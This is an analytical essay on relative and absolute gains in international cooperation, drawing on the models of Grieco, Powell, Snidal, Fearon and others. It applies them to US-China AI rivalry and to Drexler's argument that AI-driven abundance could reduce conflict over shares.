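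States may disagree about how to measure relative gains. Suppose A starts with 100, B starts with 50, and they have a joint gain of 24 to divide. An equal split leaves A with 112 and B with 62, which keeps the gap at 50 but lowers the ratio of A to B from 2 to about 1.8. To keep the ratio at 2, A needs 16 of the 24 and B gets 8. A can call this division balanced because it preserves their relative strength, but B can object that A is getting twice as much.

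Predicting the gains is often harder. Grieco's remedy was to include escape clauses and opportunities to renegotiate, so that a state can sign knowing it can leave if its partner gains too much. This works if the imbalance grows slowly and stops growing when the state leaves. Tariff cuts usually meet both conditions, but joint work on AI might not meet either, since the partner could pull far ahead before the state noticed and would keep what it had learned after the state left.

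## Models of when relative gains matter: the cost of war and the number of states

Robert Powell proposed deriving a state's sensitivity to relative gains, Grieco's k, from the state's circumstances. His *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) assumes that all states want only absolute gains and varies the constraints they face. In the model, a state cares about a partner's larger gain only when the partner could later use it in a war. When the cost of war is low enough to make an attack worthwhile, unequal cooperation breaks down, as neorealists expect. The same states cooperate when the cost is high, as institutionalists expect. Many of the differences between the two theories are therefore special cases of one model.

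Economists treat firms in much the same way. They assume that a firm wants profit whether it has a hundred competitors or none, and they explain its prices by the market it operates in. Realists and institutionalists instead made different assumptions about what states want. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* describes Powell's complaint that this made their dispute about assumptions, which evidence of how states behave could not settle.

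### What fighting costs, and what A does

An example in the spirit of Powell's model shows how this works. Two states hold 100 each, and a deal gives A 10 and B 30, so they end up with 110 and 130. Either can then attack. The winner takes all 240, each side's odds depend on the square of its wealth, and each side pays the cost of fighting whoever wins. B's chance of winning is

130² / (110² + 130²) = 16,900 / 29,000,

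or 58.3 percent. That chance of getting 240 is worth 139.9 to B, which already has 130. B therefore gains from attacking if fighting costs it less than about 9.9, or 4.1 percent of the total.

A can work this out before signing. If fighting costs each side 20, B will not attack and A will keep its 110, so A signs. If fighting costs each side 5, B will attack, and A can expect 41.7 percent of 240, minus the 5, which is about 95. Without the deal, the two are equally strong, neither gains from attacking, and A keeps its 100. A therefore refuses because it expects B to use its wealth against it, not because it cares about B's wealth for its own sake.

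In Grieco's terms, A behaves as if k were about 0.74 when fighting costs 5, and as if k were zero when fighting costs 20. Its apparent k also changes with the deal. If the division were 10 and 14, B would gain from attacking only if fighting cost it less than 2. A would therefore sign if fighting cost 5, again as if k were zero. Every unit of the gap hurts A equally in Grieco's formula, but in this model a small gap does A no harm and a larger one can lead A to reject the deal.

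A may not know what fighting would cost. Suppose the cost is either 5 or 20 for each side, and B knows which. If A signs, it ends up with about 95 if the cost is 5 and 110 if it is 20, so it does better on average by signing unless it thinks there is more than a 67 percent chance that the cost is 5. A government that always planned for the worst would refuse far more often. But this calculation is based on A valuing a 42 percent chance of 240 as much as a certain 100. A government that would cease to exist if it lost the war would probably want much better odds before it signed.

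How much extra wealth improves a state's odds of winning a war matters as much as the cost of fighting. The deal in the table stays at 10 and 30; only the rule for converting wealth into a chance of winning varies.

| Odds depend on | B's chance of winning | B gains from attacking if fighting costs less than | As a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 54.2% | 0 | 0% |
| Wealth squared | 58.3% | 9.9 | 4.1% |
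| Wealth cubed | 62.3% | 19.5 | 8.1% |
| Wealth to the fourth power | 66.1% | 28.7 | 11.9% |

In the first row, B's chance of winning equals its share of the total, so before costs a war would on average leave B with what it already has. Any cost is then enough to keep the peace, and A can ignore the division. In the last row, a modest lead in wealth gives a large military advantage, and A refuses even when fighting costs 20.

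The example also assumes that B can turn all its wealth into military strength. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* notes, more realistically, that states choose between spending on weapons and on things like schools and parks. Suppose all of A's 10 has military use, but only 10 of B's 30 does. The two are then equally strong, and a war is worth 120 to B before costs, less than the 130 it has without fighting. A deal that makes B richer in ways that do not help it fight should therefore worry A much less than one that adds the same amount to B's arsenal.

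### Why they may fail to bargain their way out

A war at a cost of 5 each would leave the two states with 230 between them instead of 240, so both could do better by agreeing on a division without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought the central puzzle about war was why the two sides do not find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. To explain a war, it is not enough to say that nothing under anarchy prevents an attack, or that an attacker expects to gain more than it loses.

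Fearon found two convincing explanations for war. Leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and they have reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. States may also be unable to commit to a settlement, because one of them would later have a reason to break it. He was less persuaded by a third, that some disputed objects cannot be divided, since states can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues.

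The commitment problem appears as soon as A tries to buy B off, because B can use whatever A gives it in a war. After the deal, with fighting at a cost of 5, B expects about 135 from a war. A could bring B to 135 by handing over 5 of its 110. If that were enough to prevent war, A should sign the deal and hand over the 5, since it would keep 105 and would have only 100 without the deal. But the extra 5 raises B's gain from attacking, before costs, from 9.9 to over 14, so B has reason to demand more. B gains from attacking whenever it holds between about 125 and 235 of the 240. If A kept giving until B no longer gained from attacking, A would have only about 5 left.

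Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) studied disputes of this kind. His main example was territory, which can strengthen the army of the state that gains it. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) identified a common mechanism in such disputes, in preventive wars and in wars that begin because striking first is an advantage. In all three, a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war.

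In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon argued that a rival's growth alone cannot explain such a war, because a rival that wants to avoid being attacked while it is still weak could offer concessions now and promise more later. But it may not keep that promise once it is strong. A's refusal to sign has the same cause as a preventive war but is much less drastic, since A can prevent the shift in power by staying out of the deal.

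B also has a remedy, but must use it early. If the deal itself gives A 15 and B 25, they end up with 115 and 125, and B's gain from attacking is just under 5. A can then sign safely, and B is 25 better off than without a deal. If B instead takes its 30 and promises to hand over 5 afterwards, A cannot rely on the promise, because B would then expect almost 135 from a war and only 125 from keeping its word. Compensation therefore works best when it is part of the original division or is paid before the stronger partner receives its gains.

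### More than two states

So far A has had one partner and one possible enemy. Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern with relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less as the number of competitors grows.

In a simple version of the argument, a state values a deal at its own gain minus the average gain of all other states. The third column of the table applies this to the deal that gives A 10 and B 14, assuming outsiders gain nothing.

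| Number of states | Average gain of the others | A's value if outsiders gain nothing | A's value if every other state gains 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | −4 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 8.4 | −4 |

If A and B are the only states, A refuses a deal that would leave it 4 behind B. If there is also a third state, C, outside the deal, A still falls 4 behind B but moves 10 ahead of C, so its position improves on balance. The gap with B matters less as the number of outsiders grows.

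Refusing a deal also becomes riskier with a third state. If A refuses when there are only two states, nobody gains, but when there are three, B can offer the same terms to C. If C accepts, A gains nothing while the others gain 14 and 10, which puts A 12 behind their average. A state that cares only about its position may therefore sign a deal it dislikes because its position would be worse if the others signed without it.

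The last column of the table shows a limit to this reasoning. Suppose the agreement produces something that every state can use whether or not it signed, such as a cleaner ocean, and A gains less than the rest because it pays more of the cost. A then falls behind everybody, and adding more states does not help. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, makes a similar objection: Snidal modelled two states cooperating while others stayed outside, and his conclusions fail for public goods with many participants. The summary bases this on a master's dissertation, so it is not strong evidence against Snidal's wider argument, but the example in the table shows that this reasoning depends heavily on outsiders gaining less than the partners do.

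The simple version also treats every other state as an equally serious rival, but adding small, harmless states would not make A less afraid of one dangerous neighbour. Suppose A puts a weight w on B's gain and spreads the rest over states that gain nothing. A then values the deal at 10 − 14w and refuses if w is above 10/14, or about 71 percent. Snidal allowed for something like this when he wrote that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states are central.

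Snidal also found that the effect of relative gains depends on the type of problem. Relative gains are important in the two-state case partly because they can make a situation look like a prisoner's dilemma. But if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, seeking relative gains changes much less. Suppose two states each gain 4 by adopting the same technical standard and nothing by adopting different ones. If one state breaks the agreement, both lose 4. That state gets no advantage over its partner, so the agreement holds however high k is. In a prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to cheat grows with k.

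### Grieco's objections

In 1993 Grieco and colleagues argued over both models. Grieco thought Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof meant to show that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states rises, does not depend on the assumptions Grieco criticized. Even if the proof is sound, how the result applies to a particular case depends on how many states count as rivals, which the proof cannot establish.

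Grieco was less critical of Powell's model, which he called constructive, but he said that it ignored other important reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing the merits of different assumptions about preferences and constraints. Powell and Snidal both saw their work as contributing to a theory that draws on realism and institutionalism and pays close attention to context.

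Grieco's objection to Powell is a good one. In the example above, B's larger gain harms A only if B attacks. But a richer B might extract concessions without going to war, for instance by threatening to cut off something A needs. The cost of fighting would then be a poor guide to A's fears. A modeller can account for this without giving states a fixed preference for relative position, by keeping A's interest in absolute gains and adding other ways for B to use its lead, each with its own cost to B.

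### Arms, trade and the price of peace

A later model gives military strength a use short of war. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), two states decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help them take territory or deter an attack, but they also affect which state gets its way on a set of disputed issues. Both states would save money by limiting their arms and settling these issues cooperatively. But if they disarm too far, one of them will prefer to attack. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

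Arming for defence makes this constraint tighter, because a state that spends heavily on deterrence gets less out of peace. Suppose two equal states each have an income of 10 a year and spend 3 of it on arms. Peace leaves each with 7 a year. A war gives each an even chance of taking both incomes, and the winner can stop arming because it has no rival. If war destroys a fraction d of the combined income, it is worth an average of 10(1 − d) a year to each state. War is better than peace if d is below 0.3, which is the share of income that goes to arms. If each state raises its spending to 4, war is better if d is below 0.4.

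An increase in A's arms can therefore make B more willing to attack, even if B knows that A only wants to defend itself. If B arms in response, peace becomes less valuable to both, and they need still more arms to deter each other. In the security dilemma, the usual account of an arms race, peaceful states arm because they are uncertain about one another's intentions. Fearon's states arm against each other even without that uncertainty, so reassurance alone would not solve their problem.

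Trade can make peace more valuable again. Suppose each state in the example also earns 2 a year from trading with the other, and war would end this trade for good. Peace is now worth 9, so war is better only if it destroys less than 10 percent. If each state earned more than 3 a year from trade, peace would be better even if war destroyed nothing.

In *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) built a fuller model of this choice. Two countries with competing claims to a resource such as land, water or oil first arm and then decide whether to fight or settle. A war gives the winner everything that survives and means it no longer has to spend on arms, but ends trade. A settlement divides the resource according to how heavily each side has armed, and the two then trade. The countries cannot commit to a division for later periods, so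 they may have to arm again before the next settlement.

The result depends heavily on how destructive war is. If war destroys enough, peace is stable for any initial division of the resource between the two countries, even if they gain almost nothing from trade. Trade then mainly determines whether they need to arm. If war is only moderately destructive, trade can keep the peace by itself, provided the countries make different enough goods to gain much from exchange. If their goods are too similar, they can have at best an armed peace, which is stable only if one country starts with considerably more of the resource.

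That last finding holds even though an even distribution makes the gains from trade largest, because evenly matched countries also arm the most, so each could save a great deal by eliminating the other. In an unequal pair, the smaller country lacks the resources to arm enough to gain much from fighting, and the larger one can keep the peace cheaply. Lieshout similarly proposed that k is higher when two states are closer in power, but he reasoned from the threat each poses to the other rather than from arms spending.

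Patience supports cooperation in Axelrod's repeated game, but in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model it makes war more attractive, because a victory saves arming costs in every later period. The results differ because a defeated country may not be able to retaliate. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite experiments by McBride and Skaperdas (2014) that support their model's prediction.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe a 2022 model by Garfinkel and colleagues that comes closer to Grieco's problem. In it, two countries can trade now and may fight later. The smaller country gains more from trade in proportion to its size. It also spends a larger fraction of its resources on arms, and the difference can be large enough that the richer country prefers not to trade. The richer country turns down a profitable exchange because its partner would spend part of the gains on weapons, even though neither country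 values being ahead for its own sake. This is Powell's argument with the decision to arm added. In a 2020 model by the same group, however, trade can reduce arming by changing the relative prices of the goods that countries exchange.

### Whether the debate was worth having

R. Harrison Wagner thought the whole dispute was a mistake. Miller's essay *War and the State* (2025), on Wagner's book of the same name, repeats the charge that scholars misused the prisoner's dilemma to judge between perspectives that were never proper theories, and that they assumed rather than explained why war happens at all. On this view, anarchy is a weak explanation for war because anarchy is always present and war is not.

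Powell (1994) made a related point in a review of the debate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, also by Miller, reports Powell's argument that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. In Powell's view, how much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security environment, including whether attack is easier than defence, so assuming the worry from the start cannot explain why cooperation fails.

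Miller goes further by separating the division of a disputed good from the benefits that follow. In his example, China and India agreed in 1993 to respect the existing line along their disputed border. This was a relative loss for India, which wanted more than it had, and Miller counts any goodwill that followed as a dividend, not an absolute gain. The distinction helps explain the border settlement, but if such a dividend includes trade that makes one side much richer, it can affect who gets the better terms in the next dispute. Powell's model is about this link, and setting the dividend aside would hide it.

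The critics are right that asking whether states "really" want absolute or relative gains leads nowhere. The models instead predict that a state will turn down a profitable deal under conditions that researchers can at least try to measure: when war would be decisive and bring few losses, when the state has only one or a few serious rivals, when the deal divides the gains very unequally, and when the side that gains more cannot compensate the other in time.

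### Do the United States and China resemble the two-state case?

The leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and each government treats the other as its main rival. A deal between them that gave one 10 and the other 14 would therefore closely resemble the first row of Snidal's table. The nearly two hundred other states change little if most cannot compete at the frontier. In the weighted version, the American government would refuse the smaller gain if it put more than 71 percent of its concern on China, whatever other states did.

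The same rivalry has the opposite effect on deals with everyone else. If the United States gains 10 from selling chips or access to models to Japan, and Japan gains 14, an American government that worries only about China values the deal at the full 10. It may even welcome Japan's larger gain if this strengthens an ally. A contest between two powers could therefore produce close cooperation within each camp and very little between the camps, which fits Snidal's suggestion that relative gains can shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate.

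Other states matter more when they can replace one of the two rivals as a supplier. If the United States refuses to sell China a machine that a Dutch or Japanese company will sell instead, China still gets most of the benefit and the American firm loses the sale. Treating the rivals as the only two states is accurate for technology that only they can provide, or that other suppliers will also refuse to sell. It is less accurate for AI models that many countries can build or copy.

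The cost of war matters as well as the number of rivals. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a war between them could cost far more than 4.1 percent of what they own. If that remains true, Powell's model suggests that they can tolerate quite unequal gains, even with no third state to weaken the rivalry. AI would make the division of gains matter more if it lowered the cost of using force or made a small lead more decisive. Even without a war, AI could make the division matter more if one country came to depend on the other's AI and had to make concessions to keep access to it.

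Compensation would have to come early, since neither side can return what it learns from a joint AI project. The country that expects to gain more could pay its partner in advance or accept a smaller share of the computing power, provided both can tell beforehand which country that is. Agreements on particular dangers may be easier to reach. Suppose both governments want to prevent the same accident, and each would be worse off if it abandoned a common safety standard. Their problem is then closer to choosing a technical standard than to a prisoner's dilemma, and they can cooperate even if each cares a lot about staying ahead.

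## Does a vastly larger total weaken concern with relative position?

In the models of war, rivals might tolerate unequal gains because fighting would do them too much damage. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who writes about future technology, argues that states will also have little reason to fight over their shares of wealth if AI makes the total large enough. He made the case in a 2018 talk and returned to it in an August 2024 essay, both titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" combines "Pareto" and "utopia", and describes futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

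### The case for settling for a fair share

Drexler accepts that dividing a fixed stock of resources is a zero-sum game, but his argument concerns a stock that both sides expect to grow enormously. He assumes that resources have diminishing returns and illustrates this with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling is worth the same. Going from 100 to 200 is worth as much to a state as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

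This assumption has some support for individuals. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites several studies finding that well-being and life satisfaction rise with the logarithm of income, and one finding that many wealthy nations are past the point where using more resources adds much to well-being. The paper argues that diminishing returns make cooperation easier, because a party loses little by giving away what it hardly needs. But these studies measure how satisfied people are with their lives, and a state that has more than its citizens can enjoy may still want the surplus for its army.

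Suppose states A and B hold 100 each. If the total grows by half, to 300, and A takes 90 percent, B is left with 30 and is much worse off. If the total grows a thousandfold, to 200,000, and A again takes 90 percent, B has 20,000, or 200 times what it started with. With a tenth of the total, B gains whenever the total grows more than fivefold. In his talk, Drexler imagined a world that ends poverty but keeps everyone's relative wealth the same, where the billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft.

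B may still resist, and this is why A should hesitate. "Greed brings risk", as Drexler put it: an attempt to take nearly everything creates a conflict that a fairer proposal would have avoided. Suppose A can have half the total by agreement, or can bid for 90 percent and fall back to its original 100 if the bid fails. Let G be the number by which the total is multiplied. Measured from where A started, half the total is worth ln G to A, 90 percent is worth ln 1.8G, and failure is worth 0. The bid is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above

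ln G / ln 1.8G.

| Total multiplied by | Value of half | Value of 90 percent | Chance of success A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% |

With growth of 50%, A should make the bid even if it is more likely to fail than to succeed, but with thousandfold growth, only if success is almost certain. Drexler used diagrams and gave no odds, so these figures and the other worked numbers below are illustrative calculations, not findings from the literature.

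Diminishing returns account for much of the effect. If A wanted as many resources as possible, the chance it needs would rise only from 29 to 56 percent.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related argument about the United States and China, which it expects to compete by default, perhaps by sabotaging each other. If abundance depends on cooperation, a smaller share of the larger total may be more than either could expect from winning. This argument doesn't require logarithms or a thousandfold expansion, because it depends on what fraction of the total a contest would destroy, not on how large the total is. If a contest would destroy 45 percent of what the two could have produced together, a winner that took 90 percent of what remained would have 49.5 percent of the undamaged total, so an equal split is better even for a state that is certain to win.

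### One decision, seen from today

Under logarithmic utility, a 90 percent share is worth 0.59 more than a 50 percent share however large the total is, as the table shows, so growth does not make the larger share less attractive. But growth does increase the value of the half that A could get by agreement, compared with A's starting point, so A has more to lose by gambling.

The result therefore depends on what happens to A if it fails. In the table, A gets none of the growth if its bid fails. If the loser instead gets a tenth of the enlarged total, A needs a chance of success above ln 5/ln 9, or 73 percent, whether the total grows by half or a thousandfold. If a failed bid leaves A with only a tenth of its original wealth, the required chance is already 82 percent when the total grows by half, and rises only to 94 percent when it grows a thousandfold. The scale of growth matters most when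 A would survive a failed bid but miss out on the growth.

Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that his argument needs decision-makers to face what is in effect a single decision about a large expansion, rather than a series of smaller ones. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. If A and B renegotiate at each doubling, and A loses only that round's growth if its bid fails, A needs a 54 percent chance of success each time, instead of the 92 percent it needs in a single decision. Governments that deal with AI one budget or one chip generation at a time may never face the single large decision that would make them cautious.

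They must also believe in the expansion beforehand. Drexler makes this a condition of his argument, and in 2018 he thought such growth was well outside what serious policymakers would discuss. A government that saw a 10 percent chance of thousandfold growth and otherwise expected 50 percent growth would make the bid if its chance of success were above 64 percent.

The same footnote contains an example that may strengthen his case. Someone who gets $100,000 a year considers two choices, one between $100,000 and $200,000 and the other between $100 million and $200 million. The two differences are equal under logarithmic utility, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on where the person choosing stands today. A simpler explanation is that the returns to wealth diminish faster than the logarithm implies. Economists measure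 this with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the index is usually above 1 for individuals and cites American federal guidelines that put it at 1.4. At 1.4, the first doubling is worth about 16 times as much as the second.

With this index, A needs a 46 percent chance of success when the total grows by half and almost 99 percent when it grows a thousandfold. The extra value of a 90 percent share over a 50 percent share now also shrinks, to about a thirteenth of what it was. So if governments are as cautious about wealth as individuals are, a larger total makes the dispute over shares less important, and the argument no longer depends on a single decision.

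Governments may not always be so cautious. Lieshout wrote that states are generally averse to risk when they stand to gain but accept risks to avoid losses. If the total grows a thousandfold, a government that compares its future wealth with its present wealth will see a 40 percent share as an immense gain, but one used to holding half the world's power may see that share as a loss and gamble to prevent it.

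### When a state also cares about its rival's gain

So far A has cared only about its own resources. Drexler allows that concern with relative status can limit the effect of abundance, though he thinks a vast increase in wealth would reduce this problem to some degree. He says the value people place on power over others remains a problem. He also asserts that defence can be stable even when resources are very unequal, so that one party's wealth need not threaten another, but he says the proof is beyond the scope of his essay. In the talk, he made the weaker claim that truly defensive systems would offer a way out of arms races if someone could build them.

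If defence is stable, A can ignore B's lead, so A's sensitivity to relative gains (k) is close to zero and the calculations above apply. If B's lead is dangerous, A's k is higher, and the effect of a larger total on A depends on how A measures its position.

In Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), U is a deal's value to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between them. Multiplying every gain by 1,000 makes U 1,000 times as large but doesn't change its sign, so under this formula no decision changes when all gains grow in proportion. If k is 3, for example, state A refuses a deal that gives it 10 and B 14, and also one that gives it 10,000 and B 14,000. If k is 1, A accepts both. A accepts either deal only if k is below 2.5.

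A formula that measures position by the ratio gives a more hopeful answer. Let A value an outcome at

ln(A's growth) + k × ln(A's holdings / B's holdings),

where A's growth is its final holdings divided by its original holdings. The deal with gains of 10 and 14 takes A from 100 to 110 and B to 114, and A accepts it if k is below 2.7. When the gains are 10,000 and 14,000, A accepts if k is below 13.8. The ratio of B to A has risen from 1.04 to 1.40, which A dislikes, but A is also 101 times as rich as before.

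The two formulas disagree because the gap in Grieco's grows as fast as A's own gain. In the other formula, the value of A's own gain keeps rising with the total, but the ratio depends only on how the two states divide it. The next table shows the highest k at which A accepts 40 percent of the total. The last row combines logarithmic utility with the raw gap, measured in units of 100.

| What A values | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
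|---|---|---|
| Own gain, less k times the gap in gains (Grieco) | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Log of own growth, plus k times the log of the ratio | 0.45 | 16.5 |
| Log of own growth, less k times the gap in holdings | 0.30 | 0.017 |

k means something different in each formula, so its values can be compared within a row but not between rows. In Grieco's formula, the limit rises at first because a 40 percent share of a modest increase leaves A with hardly any gain, but it never exceeds 2. In the ratio formula, the limit keeps rising, by about 5.7 for each further tenfold increase in the total. In the last row, a larger total makes A far less willing to accept, because the gap is about 667 times as large in the second column as in the first, while the value of A's own growth is only about 37 times as large.

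Abundance therefore reassures a government that worries about the balance of forces, but it makes a government more worried if it fears a decisive weapon with a fixed price, such as one that would make its nuclear deterrent useless. If the total starts at 200 and grows by half, a rival with 60 percent of it has 60 more than state A, which has the rest, to spend on such a weapon. If the total grows a thousandfold, the rival has 40,000 more.

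Concern with the ratio also makes the original gamble more attractive. Suppose a failed bid for 90 percent stops the growth for both states and leaves each with its original 100.

| Sensitivity (k) | Chance A needs, growth by half | Chance A needs, thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 92% |
| 1 | 13% | 71% |
| 3 | 5% | 49% |

A larger total still raises the chance of success A needs before it bids in every row, but at k = 3 that chance rises only to about 50 percent. Success would leave A nine times as strong as B, and that advantage is worth the same to A however large the total is. A would be more careful if failure let B take all the growth, and would then need an 81 percent chance of success at k = 3 and thousandfold growth.

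The argument that rivals should cooperate to avoid a destructive contest is more fragile. If the contest would destroy 45 percent of the total, a state that cares only about its own wealth prefers an equal split to certain victory, but only by a small margin. If A also cares even slightly about the ratio, with a k of about 0.005, it would rather win the contest.

### The quarrel over the division

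Suppose A and B both prefer any division between 40–60 and 60–40 to having no deal. They still have to choose one. In the ratio formula, getting 60 percent instead of 40 is worth

0.405 × (1 + 2k)

to A. The size of the total does not appear in this expression, so making the good larger does not end the zero-sum contest that *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* describes.

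Growth does mean that states lose more by leaving the contest unsettled. Fearon's 1998 model of bargaining, in which each side waits for the other to give in, can illustrate the effect. Suppose the only two deals are 60–40 in A's favour and 60–40 in B's, neither state grows until they agree, and both discount the future at 10 percent a year. If k is zero, the expected delay is about 11 years when the total would grow by half and less than four months when it would grow a thousandfold. In Fearon's original setting, multiplying all payoffs by a thousand left the delay unchanged. Here the delay falls because the advantage of getting 60 percent rather than 40 stays the same, while each side loses more by waiting a year.

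Concern with relative position brings back some of the delay. At k = 3 and thousandfold growth, A and B can expect to wait about two years and seven months. If the total grows by half, they never agree on either deal, because each would rather have nothing than 40 percent. Both would accept an equal split in every case, so they may avoid the delay if they can propose one. But an equal split is an obvious compromise only for states that start equal and measure their positions in the same way.

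### When people have enough but rank still matters

Drexler argues that some human desires can be fully satisfied, so the value of extra resources should fall even faster than the logarithm implies. This strengthens his case if the resources serve only consumption, but it can weaken his case if states also care about their relative position.

Suppose A now values its own growth at 1 − 1/g, where g is the factor by which its wealth multiplies. Doubling its wealth is worth 0.5 to A, growing tenfold is worth 0.9, and no amount of growth is worth more than 1. Position still counts as k times the log of the ratio of A's wealth to B's. A accepts 40 percent of the total if k is below 0.41 when the total grows by half, and below about 2.5 when it grows a thousandfold. Further growth hardly changes that limit. At k = 3, A refuses 40 percent of the total even if it grows a millionfold, because more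 wealth adds almost nothing A values and only a better position could change its decision.

A state in this situation also loses little by harming its rival. A trade restriction might cost A 1 percent of its wealth and B 2 percent. With the logarithm, A imposes it only if k is above 1, however rich A is. If A's wants can be satisfied, the threshold falls to 0.67 once its wealth has grown by half, and to 0.001 once it is a thousand times as rich. A is no more ambitious than before, but its main reason for restraint is gone, because losing 1 percent of its wealth now makes almost no difference to anyone at home.

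*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a similar shift among consumers. As AI drives down the cost of whatever machines can do, people seek status more and usefulness less, and the relative price of goods that cannot be multiplied rises. People already pay more for live theatre and handmade objects because these do not scale, and proof that a human took part could become a luxury. The paper is about markets, and it is unclear whether governments behave like these consumers. But growth cannot create more room at the top among states either, since only one can have the strongest army.

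Some scarce things are physical, such as land, harbours and energy connections. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models what happens to their price when AI makes other goods cheap. People in the model divide a basic resource among an automated good, a good in fixed supply, and direct use of the resource itself. As automation improves, each unit of the automated good costs less, but people also buy more of it. If they buy so much more that their total spending on it rises, less of the resource is left for the fixed good, and its price falls. If their appetite is limited and their total spending on it falls, they use part of the savings to bid up the price of the fixed good.

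Which of these happens depends on how fast the value of extra units declines. Song measures this by the curvature of marginal utility, which is the same as the index of relative risk aversion and is again 1 for logarithmic utility. With the settings in Song's illustration, a thousandfold rise in productivity changes the price of the fixed good, in units of the basic resource, as follows.

| Curvature for the automated good | Price before | Price after |
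|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.8 | 6.0 | 9.8 |

The price in the last row has a ceiling of 10, which it approaches as spending on the automated good dwindles to nothing.

Drexler's argument about sharing the new output is strongest when curvature is above 1, because a rich state then cares little about getting more of it. The difficulty is that the things AI cannot produce also become more valuable when curvature is above 1. Drexler suggested in his talk that great abundance would make a fight over resources in the South China Sea look absurd. He may be right about fish and gas, which a rich world could replace. But the sea is also a shipping route and a place to station forces, and more output cannot replace it for those uses.

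Chips could either lose their scarcity value or keep it. Song shows that a fixed stock of computing power can lose nearly all of that value if better technology lets the same chips meet a demand that has stopped growing. But if computing power sets a hard limit on output, and people want more than the limit allows, its owners keep earning a high return. States would then have a lasting reason to compete for it, even if everything else were cheap.

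### When the prize grows and the cost of fighting does not

A larger total also means more to gain from an attack. In the earlier example, in which a deal left A with 110 and B with 130, B could gain about 9.9 from an attack before subtracting the cost of fighting, and a cost of 20 was enough to deter it. If the states hold 110,000 and 130,000, the gain is about 9,900. A cost of 20 would no longer deter an attack, but a cost of 20,000 would deter B as before. Deterrence depends on the cost of fighting as a fraction of the total, so a larger total makes attack more tempting unless the cost grows at least in proportion.

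That example assumes that states maximize expected wealth, but the problem remains if wealth has diminishing returns. Suppose A and B hold half each, a war leaves the winner with 90 percent and the loser with 10 percent, and both value their wealth logarithmically. If each holds 100 and fighting costs each of them 10, a state needs an 81 percent chance of winning before it attacks. If both become a thousand times as rich and the cost stays at 10, the required chance falls to 73 percent. If the cost also rises a thousandfold, to 10,000, the required chance stays at 81 percent. Logarithmic states are cautious, but growth alone does not make them more cautious. A logarithmic state would never risk a war that might leave the loser with nothing, since the log of zero is minus infinity, but this is equally true before any expansion.

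The losses from destroyed cities, factories and data centres should grow roughly with wealth, because a richer country has more to destroy. Losses from disrupted trade probably grow with it too. But wealth may not raise the cost of carrying out a cyberattack, or a strike that disarms the other side before it can respond. If AI made such attacks work, the attacker's cost could stay small while the potential gain grew a thousandfold.

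However, greater wealth could discourage war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people become much more willing to pay to extend their lives as they get richer, so societies spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. It also cites evidence that rising incomes make war less likely. If a war would kill many of the attacker's own citizens, the value people place on those lives could grow faster than the value of what the attacker could win, and a richer world would then be safer. This protection is weaker if machines do the fighting, or if the leaders who decide on war don't answer to the people who would die in it.

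Arms spending also matters because victory ends the need for it, as in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model. In the earlier example of two states that each earn 10 a year and spend 3 of it on arms, war was the better choice if it destroyed less than 30 percent of their combined income. If their incomes rise to 10,000 and each still spends only 3 on arms, war is better only if it destroys less than 0.03 percent, since victory saves them only a tiny share of their income. If they keep spending 30 percent on arms, as rivals quite likely would, the limit stays at 30 percent. In Fearon's 2018 model, arms also influence how states settle disputes, so each state has reason to arm more as the disputed issues become more valuable.

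### How much growth is enough

For two states that start equal and measure their position by the ratio, the ratio formula says exactly how much growth makes an unequal deal acceptable. A accepts a share s of the total if

G > (1/2s) × ((1 − s)/s)^k.

For a 40 percent share, the total has to grow a little more than fourfold at k = 3 and 72-fold at k = 10. For a 30 percent share at k = 10, it has to grow nearly 8,000-fold, so even Drexler's thousandfold increase would not be enough.

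The same condition gives the smallest share that A will accept, and so the room that A and B have for compensating each other.

| Sensitivity (k) | Smallest share, growth by half | Smallest share, thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 43% | 2% |
| 3 | 47% | 13% |

If k = 3 and the total grows by half, A and B can agree only on divisions between 47–53 and 53–47. A small error in predicting the gains could push the result outside that range. If the total grows a thousandfold, both prefer any division between 13–87 and 87–13 to no deal, so both can still prefer the deal even if they badly misjudged the gains.

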